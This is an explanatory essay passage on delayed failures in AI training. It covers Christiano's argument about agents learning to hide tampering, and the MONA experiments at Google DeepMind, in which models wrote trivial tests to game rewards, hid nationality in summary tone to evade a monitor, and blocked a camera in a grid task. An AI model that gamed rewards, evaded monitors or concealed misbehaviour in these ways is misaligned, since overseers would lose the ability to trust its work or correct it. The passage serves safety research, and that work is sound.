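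Strategic systems respond to the prospect of a later review, whereas a habit would not change until retraining. Suppose the agent believes that developers will reopen a fraction p of its scores in January. Typing in the year then succeeds with probability 0.95(1 − p), while reading the clock still succeeds with probability 0.90. Reading the clock is better once p exceeds about 5%, so a small chance of a later review could be enough to change the agent's choice. The late version of o3 behaved similarly when it came to believe that its grader rewarded honesty. But the good behaviour would last only as long as the belief, and an agent that could tell which tasks developers would reopen could take care on those alone. METR concludes that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading detection, because that would require deep access to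 the developer's internal systems.

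## What happens when late failures are fed back into training

The simplest remedy for late failures is to wait longer before scoring. A company could leave each repair unscored for 90 days or a year, and train its agent only on results that have lasted. It could also score each repair immediately and correct the score later. If a program fails in January, for example, someone would trace the failure to an edit made the previous March, label that edit as bad and retrain the agent. Either method should eventually remove a habit such as typing the current year into the code. But both are slow, and retraining a capable enough agent on late failures might replace that habit with a worse one.

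### The cost of waiting

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and the company waits 90 days before scoring each one. The agents will have taken 900,000 actions before the first score arrives. If 1% contain a fault (an invented figure), 9,000 of those actions will be faulty.

The company needs another 90 days to find out whether its retraining worked. If every round of retraining halves the fault rate, the agents introduce 9,000 faults in the first 90 days, 4,500 in the next 90, and so on, for a total approaching 18,000. With a one-day wait and the same improvement per round, the total would be about 200. A 90-day wait also allows only four rounds a year, so the company may replace the model before it has corrected much. Christiano's limit for low-stakes settings grows with the delay in the same way.

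Labelling failures as they surface lets training continue without a wait, but it counts every repair that hasn't failed yet as a success. If faults are equally likely to surface at any time within 90 days, about half of those introduced in the past 90 days are still hidden on any given day, and training will reward the repairs that contain them. The company can avoid this by leaving recent repairs out of the training data, but then it must again wait for faults to surface before training on those repairs.

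Training is also harder when tasks have many steps. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in an essay that AI will be most useful for work that people can check on its own merits, and less useful for long-term strategy. One of their reasons is that an agent rewarded only at the end of a long series of steps learns little when each step could ruin the attempt. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps and fewer than 1% get through 500.

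Retraining also has to be possible once the failure is known. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this method patching and list its assumptions. Somebody must recognize that the behaviour was bad, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and replace the running agent with the corrected one, all before serious damage occurs. They think these assumptions are reasonable for current systems but may fail for later ones. Late failures most threaten the assumptions that people will recognize the bad behaviour and replace the agent in time, because people may never connect the failure with the action, and the damage builds up while they wait.

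### Learning what people will notice

In a comment on the essay by Barak and Edelman, Paul Christiano illustrated a less obvious danger with a company that uses AI to write its software. The company could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its decisions, or it could run the code, monitor its use of resources and see what users report in the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, especially when the AI is a better programmer than the people checking its work. But judging code by its results also rewards anything that makes the first hour look good, including software that hides evidence of trouble, alters logs or destroys users' complaints.

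Christiano thought that small cases of tampering with short-term measurements were likely and would do little harm. He "wildly" guessed that there was a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods. He gave no figure for what might follow when companies try to fix it.

A company might discover tampering later, by speaking to users directly or noticing that customers aren't coming back, and train the system not to repeat it. This would soon remove the tampering it had found. But a system could avoid the penalty either by never tampering or by tampering only in ways the company wouldn't catch later. In the second case, the company would have a system that pursues long-term goals, when it only wanted help with a short task. If the company trains away every problem it can find and correct, the remaining problems may be ones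 it can't correct.

Christiano compares this to *overfitting*, where a model matches its training examples without learning the general rule behind them. The company wants a system that never misbehaves, but its labels record only whether somebody eventually noticed misbehavior. A system that hides its misbehavior well enough therefore fits the labels perfectly.

He adds that the same result could happen without training on the incidents. Suppose 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. The systems with short-term goals keep getting caught taking short-term opportunities to tamper, so developers stop using them and select the systems with long-term goals.

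That example leaves out systems that do honest work. Suppose that of 100 systems, 80 tamper for a quick gain, 15 are honest and 5 tamper only in ways that nobody will discover (these figures are invented). If developers discard every system they catch, 20 remain, and the hidden tamperers' share rises from 5% to 25%. Honest systems still outnumber them three to one, because both kinds receive the same late labels. The outcome therefore depends largely on how easily training produces each kind to begin with. If tampering still raises the early score, that could also give the hidden tamperers an advantage.

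Training can also delay failures without the agent having any foresight. If the billing company penalizes every repair that fails within a year, training eliminates repairs with the year typed in. It doesn't penalize repairs that look up the year in a table ending in 2030, or those that read the clock. The company has only lengthened the evaluation window, and an agent would learn to use the table only if that scored better than reading the clock. Christiano worries about an agent that works out what the company will notice and uses that knowledge in every task, including tasks where nobody has yet found a failure.

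### Whether companies would notice and act

In the discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay, Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore the problem Christiano had described. They might do so because everything seemed to be going well and nobody listened to the few researchers who raised the alarm, or because competition forced them to carry on even though everyone accepted the danger. Edelman thought both scenarios required AI systems to hide their tampering almost perfectly. He expected some of the damage to become visible and alarm people.

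Christiano agreed that tampering would almost certainly cost companies something, and he didn't expect AI systems to be very good at it until they had been trained to be. But he doubted that companies would solve the problem just because they noticed it. If a problem is common enough to reduce profits, a company can often remove the symptoms quickly with more training. This is a strong reply to the point that some failures always slip through, because each of them can become another training example. Christiano thought companies would probably adopt an easy technical solution if there were one, but otherwise he expected the companies willing to train away whatever they found to have a competitive advantage.

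Another participant compared the situation to climate change, where decades of evidence have produced a slow response. Edelman replied that emissions are hard to control because nearly all the harm falls on people other than the emitter. He thought an untrustworthy AI system was more like an untrustworthy employee or shoddy accounting, which put the company itself at risk and which companies already spend money to avoid. He granted that the argument would be convincing if the harm fell almost entirely on others.

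The cases in earlier sections suggest that whether a company acts on late failures depends on the product. Google showed fewer adverts once it found that poor ones lost it clicks, but a chatbot company loses nothing when a user's friend never gets an apology. The participant who had raised climate change expected society to bear most of the harm, because punishing visible failures would make them rarer everywhere and companies would take this as proof of success. The participant compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each dose makes sense to the person taking it.

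Barak questioned whether a company would keep training its system after release. The system might be like a consultant with thousands of years of experience who is brought in for one project and has no stake in how the code performs later. Christiano answered that a system that behaves as it did in training will keep choosing actions that would have scored well there. If it behaves very differently, it will probably do worse work, which gives the company a reason to resume training.

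Barak also expected companies to divide the work among many systems, with some writing code and others rewarded for finding bugs in it. Christiano welcomed this but doubted it would be enough once the systems knew much more than their supervisors. He compared that situation to people with no knowledge of software supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. Still, he could accept a 75% chance that none of this becomes a problem, and he considered 90% too high but plausible.

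All of this assumes that harm can go unnoticed for a long time. In a related online discussion, a sceptic asked for a task that people would often give to AI with a drawback nobody would notice for months or years. The sceptic argued that car crashes and broken websites are obvious at once, and that somebody whose money is stolen will complain. The reply was that employees already cause harm that goes unnoticed at first. Programmers cut corners and leave faults that surface much later, and officials have plotted coups while seeming loyal.

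The sceptic replied that these are very different abilities. Suppose a model builds websites that display badly on large screens, and all the raters have ordinary screens. The model could easily learn to repeat the fault without distinguishing raters who missed it from raters who liked the page, or trying to hide it. This is unforeseeing deferral, and labelling the later complaints should fix it.

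The sceptic is probably right about sudden, traceable failures such as a misdated invoice. Small effects spread over many people are harder to attribute to the system, and nobody can label a harm for retraining without attributing it first. Pandora needed a very large experiment to measure how adverts gradually drove listeners away. Without a comparison group, the company could have blamed a rival service or the season.

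### What experiments support

Experiments support the early part of Christiano's argument best. Systems trained on immediate results learn to exploit the way people measure those results, and the simulated booking assistant found a new way to do so after a filter stopped it from lying.

Support is weaker for the idea that a longer window produces longer-range behaviour. The simple learners studied by Krueger and colleagues did develop longer-range behaviour, but the change was an improvement and involved no foresight.

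None of these experiments penalized failures that people had found late and then looked for failures that appeared even later. The idea that training on late failures teaches agents to hide them for longer is therefore an inference. A company with long records could begin to check it by training an agent only on failures that surface within 90 days, then counting those that surface between 90 days and a year. An agent that has learned to do sound work should produce fewer of both. If only the early failures become rarer, the agent has just learned to avoid failures that surface within 90 days.

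### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose almost the opposite of waiting longer. Their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), gives an action no credit for rewards the agent earns later. Instead, an *overseer*, the person or model that supplies the reward, estimates how useful the action will be.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action's credit is

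r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the actions that follow, and γ is the discount factor. MONA replaces everything after r₁ with the overseer's approval, A:

r₁ + A.

The overseer decides on A without seeing what the action leads to. An agent that acts now to make a high r₂ easier to earn gains nothing from doing so unless the overseer thinks the action is a good idea.

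In the main experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests from a description of the problem, then wrote a program, which the researchers scored by how many of those tests it passed. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered.

One of the problems was to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If all ten tests use triangles that do, a program that always answers "true" passes every one. The experiment gave the tests a tenth of the weight of the program. If the program would pass only 70% of a thorough set of tests (an invented figure), the rewards are:

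| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Too easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Without discounting, ordinary training favours the easy tests by 0.3, while MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them. The results fit this difference. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was therefore high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. The researchers repeated both kinds of training ten times.

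Barak and Edelman had imagined nearly the same case, in which an AI that writes code produces a bad test and accepts a low score now so that its later work will pass. They thought this worry was unfounded because developers would train the system on each task separately. The experiment supports them on this point, but it also shows how easily the problem appears when training adds up rewards across tasks.

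In the second experiment, a model reviewed fictional loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, but checking whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time.

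The model with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without using nationality, but it rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It made a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 appear to be in good financial shape, but wrote that an otherwise identical English teacher had "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's performance fell sharply. The swap did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

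The monitor's penalty may have had little to do with the model hiding nationality in the tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but not necessarily that penalties teach models to hide what they are doing.

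A third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score with two boxes. The agent loses 0.01 points per step, so the second point is worth up to 100 extra steps. Agents that counted rewards only a few steps ahead didn't learn to block the camera, but those that looked further ahead did. When the overseer's estimates were poor, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task at all. At some intermediate distances they could do it without blocking the camera, though in practice developers wouldn't know which distances those were.

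### Why approval must not depend on outcomes

The more approval depends on real outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer see what happened before giving approval. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and based the approval on the resulting decision. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

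This result and the shopping experiments, where simulated hindsight made chatbots more honest, appear to conflict because their outcomes measured different things. Hindsight showed whether customers who wanted an 8K television had bought one. In the loan task, the outcome itself rewarded decisions based on nationality, which nobody wanted. Later evidence helps when it brings the score closer to what people care about, but it can do harm when the later measure is also wrong or the agent can influence it.

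### What the overseer fails to foresee

MONA doesn't prevent a bad action that is rewarded within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the agent may still have an incentive to win approval by bad means within one step. Developers could use shorter steps, which are easier to judge, but harm that appears later can come from as little as one edited line.

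Under MONA, the agent has no reason to avoid a late cost that the overseer's prediction leaves out. In the earlier notation, waiting gives a score of E + L, where L is the late effect that people observe, while MONA gives E plus the overseer's prediction of L.

An imperfect forecast can still discourage a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point early and loses 10 points later, and the overseer foresees the loss in a fraction q of cases. The shortcut then earns 1 − 10q points on average, so it lowers the agent's average score once the overseer foresees the loss in more than one case in ten. But this works only if the agent can't tell which cases the overseer will miss. For example, if a programmer reliably spots years typed directly into the code but never spots a certain kind of database fault, training would remove the typed-in years and leave the database faults.

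Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best possible policy if the overseer always knew how valuable each action's consequences would be if the best possible actions followed. Real overseers don't know this, and asking better forecasters can backfire. If the loan agent's overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to give higher approval without learning why.

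MONA also prevents an agent from learning strategies that work for reasons its overseer doesn't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. The researchers therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face has since strengthened the case for MONA, although MONA would help only if training had encouraged such plans.

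### Delayed penalties for two kinds of learner

How well a delayed penalty works depends on whether the learner can anticipate it. Suppose the company with 10,000 actions and 100 faults a day announces that it will penalize any fault that surfaces within 90 days. It retrains its agents when it has collected the first 90 days of penalties. One agent predicts penalties and tries to avoid them, while the other changes only through training:

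| | Agent that anticipates the penalty | Agent changed only by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | Avoids faults it expects to surface in time | Introduces about 9,000 faults, as before |
| After retraining | Changes little if its predictions were right | Introduces fewer faults like those penalized |
| Faults that take longer than 90 days | May continue or become more common | Become rarer if they resemble the penalized ones |
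| If the company drops the penalty | May go back to its old behaviour at once | Keeps the new habit until training changes it |

The penalty can deter an agent that anticipates it, as a clawback can deter a manager. It can prevent harm from the first day, but only if the agent has a goal that the penalty threatens and believes the company will find the fault.

Retraining requires none of this, and the company can use the same records to train the agent's successor. But retraining needs actual examples, whereas an announcement alone could influence an agent that anticipates penalties. If the company traces only one fault in a thousand back to the action that caused it, the first 9,000 faults yield nine examples. A larger penalty per example wouldn't make up for having so few, because all nine may be of the same kind.

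An agent can also move from one column of the table to the other. Repeated training on failures found after different delays gives a capable model many examples of what people notice and when. If using this information improves its score, training that at first corrected a habit could later teach the model to anticipate penalties.
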